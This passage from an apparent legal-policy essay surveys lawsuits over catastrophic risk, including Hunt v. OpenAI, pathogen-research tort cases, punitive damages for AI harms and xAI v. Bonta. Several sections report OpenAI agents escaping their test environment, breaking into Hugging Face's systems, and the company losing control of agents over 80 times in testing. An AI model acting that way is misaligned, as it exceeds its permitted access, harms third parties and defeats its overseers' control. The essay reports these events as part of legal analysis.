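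Federal judges may also appoint their own expert, though they seldom do. In the collider case, a judge could have asked an astrophysicist with no ties to CERN to check the argument about neutron stars. Winters (2013), in *False Certainty*, thinks risk is too speculative to suit federal courts, and argues that judges should look for signs that a numerical risk assessment does not deserve their usual deference. An assessment by the organisation that wants to run the experiment looks like one such sign.

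Some of the warnings about AI have come from people who stand to profit from it. In their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other November plaintiffs quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". They also quote Elon Musk comparing AI development to "summoning the demon". Courts generally let a plaintiff use the opposing party's own statements as evidence, and people seldom exaggerate the dangers of what they sell. But a company can also attract investors by describing its product as powerful enough to end the world, and the earlier Hawaii plaintiff, who quoted the same sentence from Altman, conceded that Altman was probably joking.

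### Before there is time for a trial

Because a catastrophe could arrive before a trial does, these plaintiffs may need a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the judge decides the case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court said that a federal plaintiff must show four things:

- The plaintiff will probably win the case.
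- The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardship favours the plaintiff.
- The order is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit had been accepting a mere possibility of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court rejected that as too lenient.

The lenient approach has some logic behind it. Richard Posner, then an appeal judge, wrote in 1986 that a judge should grant the order if

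P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

Here P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and H<sub>d</sub> is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose that stopping the collider would have cost $1 billion, and that we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million. If winning at trial means proving that the machine would kill everyone, the formula supports an injunction whenever P is more than about 1 in 80 million. A plaintiff could then stop almost any experiment by alleging a large enough catastrophe, even a very unlikely one.

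*Winter* requires harm to be likely, whatever its size. This is too strict for catastrophic risks, because no ordinary reading of "likely" covers a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. California's courts have more room to weigh the size of the harm. They consider the chance of success together with the harm each side would suffer, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

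Private plaintiffs might also be unable to afford an injunction. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction normally requires the plaintiffs to put up security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Four nonprofits could not cover the losses of five AI companies, so they would need the judge to waive the security or set a nominal amount.

### Keeping ChatGPT out of Hawaii

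Seventeen years after the collider case, the same federal court heard one about AI. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer living in Hawaii, sued OpenAI on 6 May 2025, representing himself. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt wrote that he had spent two years trying to get state legislators to regulate AI, but their bills had died early. He wanted the court to make OpenAI keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had once endorsed, such as spending 20 per cent of its resources on safety research.

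*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, records five claims by Hunt, all under state law. He alleged that ChatGPT was a public nuisance and a defective product, and that OpenAI had designed it negligently and failed to warn users. He also relied on the public trust doctrine, under which Hawaii must protect natural resources for its people. MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) quotes him citing the 2024 Nāwahine settlement, in which the state promised young climate plaintiffs that it would cut transport emissions. A settlement binds only the people who agree to it, so it was weak support against a private company.

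OpenAI argued that Hunt had no standing, that AI safety was a political question for Congress and the President, and that his claims failed in any case. On 17 September 2025, Judge Jill Otake agreed that Hunt had no standing and left the political question undecided.

Otake reviewed the complaint's claims of injury sentence by sentence. Hunt alleged that AI "could" disrupt jobs, that tourism "faces potential disruption", and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Otake found that none of these harms was certainly impending and that none would affect Hunt differently from other residents. The judge also found that his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake, citing a 1988 ruling against a computer specialist who had sued over the role of computers in launching nuclear weapons.

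Hunt's argument on the remedy also failed, because banning OpenAI from Hawaii would leave its competitors free to sell similar systems there. He cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court accepted a partial remedy as enough, but Otake pointed out that Congress had expressly authorised that kind of lawsuit. She also quoted a California judge who told other people suing OpenAI that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

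Otake rejected the public trust claim for good because the doctrine governs what the state must do. She gave Hunt until 8 October to rewrite the other four claims, and plaintiffs generally cannot appeal a dismissal that lets them try again. Hunt filed a new complaint and asked again for an emergency order, and the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). The company replied that Hunt's fears were still about the future and that an order covering one state would not remedy them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

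A better complaint could have solved part of this problem by describing harm to Hunt himself, but an order against one company in one state still could not have protected him from AI in general. The November plaintiffs have partly addressed this by suing five companies at once, though an order against those five would not bind developers in China.

Events have also changed what a plaintiff can allege. When Hunt sued, the dangers he described lay mostly in the future. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face has not sued, but it has a real, recent injury and could point to later incidents to show that it might happen again.

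### State courts

Article III does not bind state courts, so each state decides who may sue in its courts. Hunt told Otake that Hawaii's highest court accepted expertise and long involvement in a public issue as grounds for standing. She replied that he had chosen a federal court and had to meet its stricter rules.

On 29 September 2026, LASST sued OpenAI in state court over the Hugging Face break-in. LASST is challenging conduct that has already happened, and it wants a far narrower injunction than the freeze sought by the November plaintiffs. OpenAI would have to stop knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents. Tyler Whitmer said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without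 merit".

LASST's main claim is that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI could be expected to answer that its agents acted on their own, but a state law in force since January 2026 bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The statute removes one argument about causation, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". That could be harder, since the company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. To show that OpenAI knew of the risk, the complaint alleges that agents had escaped their test environment weeks earlier, and that OpenAI took the affected software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later.

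LASST must also show an injury. Since a 2004 ballot initiative, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the break-in. A federal judge would probably rule that LASST can't create standing by choosing to spend its own resources, but California's Supreme Court is more generous. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), it held that a doctors' group could sue an insurer after spending 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to a policy that threatened its mission, provided that the time was not preparation for the lawsuit. LASST's argument closely follows that ruling. OpenAI can argue that LASST, which exists largely to bring and support lawsuits, spent its hours preparing for one.

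The four November plaintiffs must pass the same test and then prove a much broader case. They call five practices unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). California has a law against hacking but no statute that forbids building superintelligence. These plaintiffs may find it easier to get into court than Hunt did, but they will still need to find a law the companies have broken.

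### Attorneys general

An attorney general can sue without being a victim. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on a consumer protection statute that lets the office sue when it decides a suit serves the public interest. It also alleges that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, and it disclaims any federal claim, which should help keep the case in state court.

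Public nuisance law is well suited to widespread dangers. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that the whole community shares, so the breadth of the harm supports a state's claim, although it counted against Hunt. Private plaintiffs usually also have to show a special injury.

Florida's complaint mostly accuses OpenAI of helping mass shooters, encouraging suicide, getting children addicted and advertising an unreliable product as trustworthy, not of risking catastrophe. But on 28 September, after the summer's break-ins, Uthmeier asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. By then, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Reuters that the company paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. If so, OpenAI did part of what Florida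 wanted before any judge had ruled. The motion may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with the break-ins and several investigations.

California sued on 16 November, four days after the nonprofits. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards from dangerous models during tests and failing to monitor them properly. It reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta used subpoenas to investigate before suing, which no charity can do, though he complains that OpenAI handed over little beyond public information and redacted messages. California can also seek financial penalties and does not have to put up security for an injunction. OpenAI said that it was working on the problem and that the suit targets something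 "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

These officials have their own priorities. Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims repeated those about teenagers and social media that states had recently settled with Meta. An attorney general who faces voters may well prefer a case about children to one about human extinction, and can settle without asking the charities that urged action.

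### Constitutional courts and future generations

Some courts abroad have ruled on dangers decades ahead. In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of the country's climate law because it set no adequate path for cutting emissions after 2030. The judges compared the emissions the law allowed with an estimate of how much carbon Germany could still release. They found that most of that amount would be used up by 2030, so later governments would have to restrict almost every part of life to stay within what was left. The law therefore threatened the future freedom of young people already alive. Parliament amended the law within months, raising the 2030 target from a 55 per cent cut to 65 per cent and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

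The German judges held that a person can be individually affected even when a very large number of others are too, so the fact that nearly everyone shared the injury did not bar the suit. They did not let unborn people sue, because the state's constitutional duty to protect the foundations of life for future generations gives people who do not yet exist no rights of their own. They also turned away two environmental associations that wanted to sue as advocates for nature.

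The European Court of Human Rights took nearly the opposite position in 2024, when it let an association of older Swiss women sue over the effects of heatwaves but rejected the applications of four women who had applied as individuals. The Philippine Supreme Court had gone further in 1993, when it allowed children to challenge logging licences on behalf of future generations.

*Juliana v. United States* was the main American attempt. In 2015, twenty-one young people and a climate scientist acting as guardian for future generations sued the federal government, arguing that its decades of support for fossil fuels had violated their constitutional rights. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted that some of the young people had been injured and that the government had contributed to their injuries. But it dismissed the case by two votes to one, holding that judges had no power to order and supervise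 a plan for replacing the country's energy system. The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences as an asteroid approaches. The case ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

The German court's remedy was easier to grant. It told parliament to repair a statute and left the details to the politicians, while the *Juliana* plaintiffs wanted a judge to oversee a national plan. A similar case over AI would need a law to challenge, or a constitutional duty to pass one. It would also need something comparable to the carbon budget, which let judges use widely accepted science to calculate when the harm would arrive, and nobody has such a figure for AI.

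The same German court had refused in February 2010 to hear the case of a German citizen who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. The judges said that even for a harm of that size, she had to explain coherently how the experiment could cause it, and that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough.

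## What can a brief in someone else's lawsuit change?

A group without standing can still put its arguments to a judge by filing an amicus brief in someone else's lawsuit. But it cannot demand documents, question witnesses, settle the case or appeal, and judges usually ignore any issue that neither side has raised. LASST helped with Encode's brief in *Musk v. Altman*, and has also used such briefs to keep strict liability available against dangerous pathogen research and to defend a California law on AI training data.

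### Getting a brief before the judge

The rules for filing an amicus brief depend on the court. Since 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court has accepted any amicus brief that a qualified lawyer files on time. Federal appeals courts let governments file freely, but a private group needs either every party's consent or the court's permission. To get permission, it must explain its interest in the case and why the brief would be useful. The brief is normally limited to half the length of a party's main brief, and it must disclose whether a party or its lawyers wrote or paid for any of it.

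New York's intermediate appeals courts require outside groups to request permission by motion before filing a brief. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, grants permission to groups that can make up for a party's weak presentation, raise points the judges might otherwise miss, or help in some other way.

Judges disagree about how readily to accept outside briefs. Richard Posner rejected one in 1997, complaining that most repeat the arguments of the side they support. Five years later Samuel Alito, then an appeal judge, favored accepting them more freely, because a court often cannot tell in advance whether a brief will help and can easily set aside a useless one.

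The best briefs supply something the parties left out. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), Dollree Mapp's lawyers mainly attacked Ohio's obscenity law. The American Civil Liberties Union used a short passage of its amicus brief to ask the Supreme Court to stop state prosecutors from using illegally seized evidence, and the Court did. A majority of the 70 former Supreme Court law clerks Kelly Lynch interviewed for a 2004 article said amicus briefs helped most in technical and specialised cases, which would seem to include cases about pathogen research.

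Judges also take facts from these briefs. The law professor Allison Orr Larsen counted 606 citations to amicus briefs in 417 Supreme Court opinions from 2008 to 2013. She worried that justices were relying on claims that no witness had sworn to and no opponent had tested.

### Do briefs change results?

Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill (2000) studied 6,141 Supreme Court cases decided between 1946 and 1995. A side with one or two amicus briefs won somewhat more often when the other side had none, but a larger advantage in briefs brought no further benefit. This suggests that judges read the briefs for information rather than just counting supporters, since a tenth brief seldom adds much.

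Paul Collins, Pamela Corley and Jesse Hamner (2015) used plagiarism-detection software to find wording that justices had taken from amicus briefs. The justices borrowed more from well-argued briefs and from those that repeated points made elsewhere in the case. The second finding is in some tension with the usual advice to say something new. Perhaps familiar arguments are easier to copy into an opinion, and a new one matters most in the rare case where it changes the question the court is deciding.

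None of this proves that a brief changed a vote, because nobody assigns briefs to cases at random. Experienced groups tend to file where they think they can win, so the side with more support might have won without it. Shared wording is closer to direct evidence, but a judge who has already decided may borrow a convenient sentence. These studies also concern the Supreme Court, which hears a few dozen cases a year and has plenty of clerks to read the filings. Their findings may not apply to an intermediate court in New York, which works under very different conditions.

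### Six factors, two descriptions of the same work

LASST's first pathogen brief was for the appeal in *McKinniss*. The plaintiffs made thirteen claims in a 125-page complaint (*Matter of McKinniss v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, New York Supreme Court, Rockland County, 2024). They alleged that EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, and the virologist Ralph Baric had created the COVID-19 virus at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which received part of a federal grant to EcoHealth. Judge Sherri Eisenpress dismissed the case in September 2023 and five months later refused to reconsider.

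The experts Marc Lipsitch, Alina Chan and Filippa Lentzos signed the brief with LASST, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel represented them without charge. The brief relied mainly on a report by an international task force on pathogen research, convened by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. All three experts had served on the task force, so they were partly citing their own work, though many other specialists had contributed to the report.

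New York courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors from section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. In a similar suit, *Vega v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2023), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, explained that no single factor is decisive. LASST objected to what Eisenpress had written about five of them.

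1. **A high risk of some harm.** Eisenpress wrote that scientific research carries no high risk of injury and that laboratory accidents are rare. LASST replied that accidents are more common than people assume, and that advancing technology is making them more likely.
2. **The likelihood that any harm will be great.** She thought it would not be. LASST answered that one accident with the wrong pathogen could cause a catastrophic pandemic.
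3. **A risk that reasonable care cannot remove.** She pointed out that the plaintiffs themselves said proper care would have prevented the release, and that laboratories have safety protocols. LASST's evidence on accidents is relevant here too, because care has not removed the risk if accidents keep happening in laboratories that follow the protocols.
4. **An activity that is not in common use.** The passages LASST challenged do not deal with this factor. Driving is common and blasting is not. Scientific research is common, but very few people make viruses more transmissible.
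5. **An unsuitable place.** Eisenpress considered a laboratory an appropriate place for research. LASST's position depends on which laboratory, since American guidance sets four biosafety levels and an experiment may need a higher one than the building provides.
6. **Danger that outweighs the value to the community.** She called coronavirus research extremely valuable and said no risk outweighed its value. LASST said the dangers of some of this research almost certainly exceed the benefits. It also cited an analysis by Geetha Jeyapragasan at MIT, who estimated that identifying a single virus capable of causing a pandemic does far more expected harm than good.

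Eisenpress's second answer is the hardest to defend. At that stage she had to assume, as the plaintiffs alleged, that a laboratory had caused COVID-19, so the harm was already enormous.

Most of the other disagreements come from how each side described the activity. Eisenpress weighed "scientific research", which includes much harmless work, while LASST weighed experiments on potential pandemic pathogens done with too little containment. Nearly every factor favours the defendant under the broad description, and most favour the plaintiff under the narrow one. LASST therefore asked the appeal court to let future judges look at the specific project.

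The third factor is still a problem for LASST, which wants strict liability for research done at the wrong biosafety level. If the right level would make the work safe, reasonable care can remove the risk, and the laboratory's fault is ordinary negligence. LASST has a stronger argument about experiments that would stay dangerous even in the best laboratory, but there are fewer of these, and the people responsible for them could say they had done everything possible.

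The judge in *Vega*, James McCormack, also gave great weight to the value of the research. He thought work towards having a vaccine ready before the next pandemic was worth the risks. A later edition of the *Restatement* drops value from the test. The newer test depends only on whether the activity creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. LASST's case would be easier to make under it, but New York courts still use the older test.

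LASST could also have argued that it was too early to decide. In *Doundoulakis v. Town of Hempstead* (1977), a case about a landfill project that damaged nearby homes, New York's highest court ordered a new trial because there was too little evidence about the danger. Eisenpress and McCormack had both ruled before anyone could call an expert.

### What the appeal courts decided

In March 2025, four judges of the New York Appellate Division, Second Department, refused LASST permission to file its brief in *McKinniss v Ecohealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), so the court never considered any of this from LASST. Someone had opposed the request, and the judges gave no reasons for refusing it. The appeal itself still seems to have been undecided in late 2026.

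LASST, Lipsitch and Lentzos did get a brief into *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance*, a federal case brought by a woman whose husband had died of COVID-19 in 2021. The trial judge, Jennifer Rochon, had dismissed the case in December 2024, partly because she feared "widespread, insurerlike liability" (quoted by Alexander (2025) on a blog about drug and device law).

In September 2025, three Second Circuit judges upheld the dismissal in *Heath v. EcoHealth All* (2025). They listed LASST among those who had filed briefs but did not discuss its brief. They relied mainly on the narrow ground that the complaint plausibly alleged only that EcoHealth had funded coronavirus research in general. It did not allege that the money had paid for the experiments Susan Heath considered dangerous. But the judges added that biomedical research is common and valuable, and that reasonable care can eliminate its risk,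 which was very close to the reasoning LASST had objected to in *McKinniss*.

The order is not a precedent, though lawyers may cite it. Heath had asked the judges to refer a question to New York's highest court, which could have settled the law statewide, but they refused. She then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court, which in February 2026 declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026). It gave no reasons, as is usual. Her claims depended on New York tort law, on which the Supreme Court has no special authority, so she had little chance of a hearing.

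A third case produced the most useful ruling for LASST. Thirteen days after *Heath*, a different appeal court dismissed another group's claims in *Golden v. EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.* (New York Appellate Division). The judges said the issue was whether each defendant's own conduct was dangerous, not whether the virus was. The plaintiffs had not alleged that EcoHealth controlled the laboratory or its methods. The judges held that the plaintiffs had not shown that paying for research created a high risk that reasonable care could not remove.

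That distinction leaves open what would happen if someone sued the laboratory. The ruling carries more weight than the order in *Heath*, because New York trial judges must generally follow it unless their own appeal court or the state's highest court decides otherwise. In May 2026 the highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, refused to hear the plaintiffs' further appeal in *Jenny Golden, etc. v EcoHealth Alliance Inc* (2026).

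The appeal judges in *Golden* were also more careful about science. The trial judge had treated the lack of agreement about the pandemic's origin as an established fact, but they declined to do so because the subject was too complex to understand without expert help. By the same logic, Eisenpress should not have declared laboratory accidents rare without hearing from an expert. However, the official text from the New York State courts cites several pages of Eisenpress's ruling with approval, including the page LASST objected to, but only to support the point about funding.

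LASST aimed only to keep the question open, and it is still open because no New York appeal court has adopted Eisenpress's broad language as binding law. But LASST probably can't claim much of the credit. One court refused its brief, another did not discuss it, and the judges in *Golden* mentioned no amicus brief. They dismissed the case on easier grounds, without ruling on the danger of research.

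The distinction also makes an American organisation that pays for dangerous experiments abroad hard to sue in New York unless it controls the laboratory, and American courts may be unable to hear a claim against the laboratory. Missouri sued China and the Wuhan Institute, among others, in 2020. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that foreign governments' immunity barred the claims about the outbreak itself, leaving only a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment.

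### Why strict liability matters, and where it fails

Carelessness is hard to prove when the work is new and the laboratory holds the records. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the laboratory caused the harm.

The liability rule also affects which experiments people do. The economist and law professor Steven Shavell explained the difference between negligence and strict liability in 1980. Under negligence, a laboratory that takes reasonable care pays nothing for accidents, however many risky experiments it runs. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident, so it has a reason to ask whether each experiment is worth doing.

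This incentive disappears once the harm exceeds what the laboratory can pay. McCormack noted that more than 1.1 million Americans had died of COVID-19. At $10 million a life, that is $11 trillion. A laboratory with assets of $100 million could pay less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of that, so it would have no more financial reason to prevent a pandemic than to prevent an accident costing $100 million. Insurance could raise the limit, but no insurer could cover trillions, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring or hear a claim.

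Claims can also be harder to win when a disaster harms many people. McCormack dismissed the negligence claim partly because New York courts try to avoid creating unlimited liability, and at least 100 million Americans had caught the virus. In *Golden*, the judges rejected a public nuisance claim because the plaintiffs had suffered the same kind of injury as everyone else who was infected. The only person injured in a laboratory accident may therefore have a better claim than one of a million victims.

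### Making small accidents pay for large ones

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for dangerous AI development, and for punitive damages after smaller accidents. Courts normally reserve punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use them to make a company pay for risking a catastrophe whose damages it could never afford.

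The following figures are invented. A company is about to release an AI system with two possible failures:

- There is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $20 million of damage, which the company can pay.
- There is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the same weakness causes a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which it cannot pay.

The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 trillion ÷ 100,000, or $10 million. Since the company will never pay for the catastrophe, a court has to collect that $10 million through the smaller accident, which happens only once in a hundred releases. The punitive award must therefore be

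$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion.

The company would owe $1.02 billion in compensation and punitive damages after the smaller accident. Before the release, it would expect to pay 1 per cent of that, or $10.2 million, which equals the expected cost of both failures. Without punitive damages, it would expect to pay $200,000 for the smaller accident, plus a negligible sum for the catastrophe. Spending $5 million on a safety measure that removed the weakness would therefore save the company money only if it expected to face punitive damages.

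The main objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, the correct award would be $100 million; if it were 1 in 10,000, it would be $10 billion. A jury would have to choose a figure after hearing experts whose estimates differed by more than a factor of 100. Weil can answer that ordinary damages include nothing for the catastrophe, so even a rough estimate would be an improvement. That is persuasive when the estimates are roughly right, but a large overestimate could drive a useful product off the market.

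Constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is fifty times the compensation. The Court has also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would include most of a catastrophe's victims. In a 1993 case, however, it upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. A supporter of Weil's plan would rely on that ruling, but it is older and involved deliberate fraud.

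The plan also depends on a suitable accident happening first. The Hugging Face break-in looks like one, since the failure raised worries about something worse, but no court can award damages for it unless the company sues. In a pathogen laboratory, the first person infected is likely to be an employee, and workers' compensation laws usually prevent employees from suing their employer over an accident. Some catastrophes may also happen without a smaller accident beforehand.

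### Defending a disclosure law

In *xAI v. Bonta*, LASST is trying to protect an existing law, California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to provide a summary of their AI system's training data, including where it came from, how much there was, and whether it contained personal information or AI-generated material. Developers must also say how they cleaned the data and how it serves the system's purpose. They don't have to release the data or their source code.

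xAI sued three days before the deadline. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and said its datasets were valuable because they were secret. It has made claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains. LASST's brief deals with the First Amendment claim.

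Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker pointed out in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

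The result may depend on which test the judges use. Courts are usually hostile to laws that compel people to speak, but much more tolerant when a business has to give customers facts about what it sells. The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. It has several parts:

1. The disclosure must be commercial speech.
2. It must be purely factual and uncontroversial.
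3. It must reasonably relate to a substantial government interest.
4. It must not be unjustified or so burdensome that it discourages protected speech.

xAI says its case fails at the first step, because commercial speech means speech that proposes a sale, and a data summary does not. In their brief, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 other signatories reply that judges developed that definition for advertising, which companies choose to do. They point out that courts have long treated compulsory food labels and drug warnings as commercial speech. xAI also objects that it has no economic reason to publish the summary. The signatories answer that a tobacco company has no economic reason to publish health warnings either, which is why the law has to require them.

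They also found a useful inconsistency. At a hearing in February, xAI's lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing that it was a trade secret. xAI can reply that the law lets food companies keep their recipes secret, but those companies still have to list their ingredients on the packet.

xAI's best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies explain how they moderated categories such as hate speech. The judges thought the law forced companies to reveal their opinions on disputed political subjects. The signatories say a data summary contains only facts, in the company's own words. That is mostly convincing, though xAI argues that the state's interest in finding "biased" models brings politics back in. They reply that bias here is usually a technical fault, such as a traffic model trained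 only on weekday journeys.

Their description of the law's benefits is less convincing. They call it a modest requirement, similar to an ingredient label, but also say it will help the public detect data linked to suicidal thoughts and child abuse images, which a short summary may not reveal. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, on a particular drawing might learn only a dataset's name and collection dates. These limits do not make the law unconstitutional, since the *Zauderer* test requires only a reasonable connection to the law's purpose.

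Unlike in *McKinniss*, every party consented to the brief, so LASST did not need the court's permission. Nineteen organisations and ten individuals signed it, including Encode, Tech Justice Law, a voice actors' association, a group that opposes pornography, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several of the individuals are law professors who specialise in free speech. Few of the signatories work mainly on catastrophic risk, and the legal argument is about consumers, health, children and privacy. LASST gained a much wider group of allies by defending the law for reasons they all shared.

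California's attorney general made many of the same points a week earlier and called the disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, which works on free speech at Columbia University, filed a separate brief about the public's need to know how AI systems work (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). If the judges uphold the law, it will be nearly impossible to tell how much LASST contributed.

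### What other laws could lose

The court's reasoning could affect laws that matter more for catastrophic risk than AB 2013. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. If the Ninth Circuit held that the lenient test applies only to advertisements, AI companies could immediately use that ruling to challenge SB 53. The ruling would not bind federal judges in New York, who follow a different appeals court, but they might find it persuasive.

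A victory for California would not necessarily protect SB 53 from a similar challenge. The number of items in a dataset is a fact, but a company's account of how likely its models are to cause a disaster, and what precautions are enough, looks more like an opinion on a disputed subject, which was the problem in *X Corp.* The state could answer that SB 53 only requires companies to describe their own practices. A ruling based entirely on the comparison with ingredient labels would leave that argument for another case.

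The signatories also relied heavily on a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling that upheld reporting requirements for drug manufacturers. When they filed the brief, the Supreme Court was considering a request to suspend that ruling, but they said their argument could rest instead on two older decisions, including one about safety notices for mobile phones in Berkeley.

The Ninth Circuit heard the xAI appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI. AB 2013 remains in force, and xAI has posted a summary. The appeal is only about Bernal's refusal to suspend the law, so the judges could agree with him without deciding how far the lenient test extends. Even if they uphold the refusal, xAI can keep challenging the law in the trial court.

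## What did legal pressure on OpenAI's restructuring achieve?

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Ten months later it completed a different restructuring, in which the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. This is the biggest change at an AI company that the advocates can claim some credit for, but others also pushed for it.

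### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A business can change its line of work whenever its owners agree, but a charity has no owners, and the law binds its property to the purpose in its founding documents. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California charity wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The appeal court held that it had to keep running a hospital, however useful the clinics might be. A charity can generally change course only when its purpose is fulfilled or no longer practical. For example, the March of Dimes, founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects once vaccines had nearly wiped out the disease.

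A charity may sell what it owns if it gets a fair price and spends the money on its charitable purpose. When Blue Cross of California became a for-profit insurer in the 1990s, state regulators made it give about $3 billion to two new health foundations. OpenAI's critics argued that this precedent did not apply, because control of the company was the nonprofit's best means of making AI safe and no sum of money could replace it.

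The state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose. Ordinary members of the public can't sue to enforce it, even though they benefit from the charity. California also allows suits by the charity itself, its directors, officers and members, and anyone to whom the attorney general grants "relator status", or permission to sue in the state's place. Donors traditionally could not sue, though some courts now let them. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco, so Delaware attorney general Kathy Jennings and California attorney general Rob Bonta both had a say in its restructuring.

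### What OpenAI wanted to change

Under its 2015 founding certificate, OpenAI is "not organized for the private gain of any person". Donations could not pay for the computing power it needed, and Microsoft and other backers wanted a return on their money (Fortune, 2025). In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit's board. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, later investors agreed to lower caps, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

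By late 2024 investors wanted OpenAI to become a more ordinary company. Those who put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. On 27 December OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that would control its own operations. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its wealth on health care, education and science.

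Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. Only shareholders can sue them for balancing these badly, and in an unlisted company the shareholders suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. At OpenAI's October 2025 value of about $500 billion, that stake would be worth about $10 billion.

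### Musk's request for an injunction

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had given it about $44 million and left in 2018. He sued in federal court in August 2024, and in November he asked for an order freezing the restructuring until trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four of his requests on 4 March, in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

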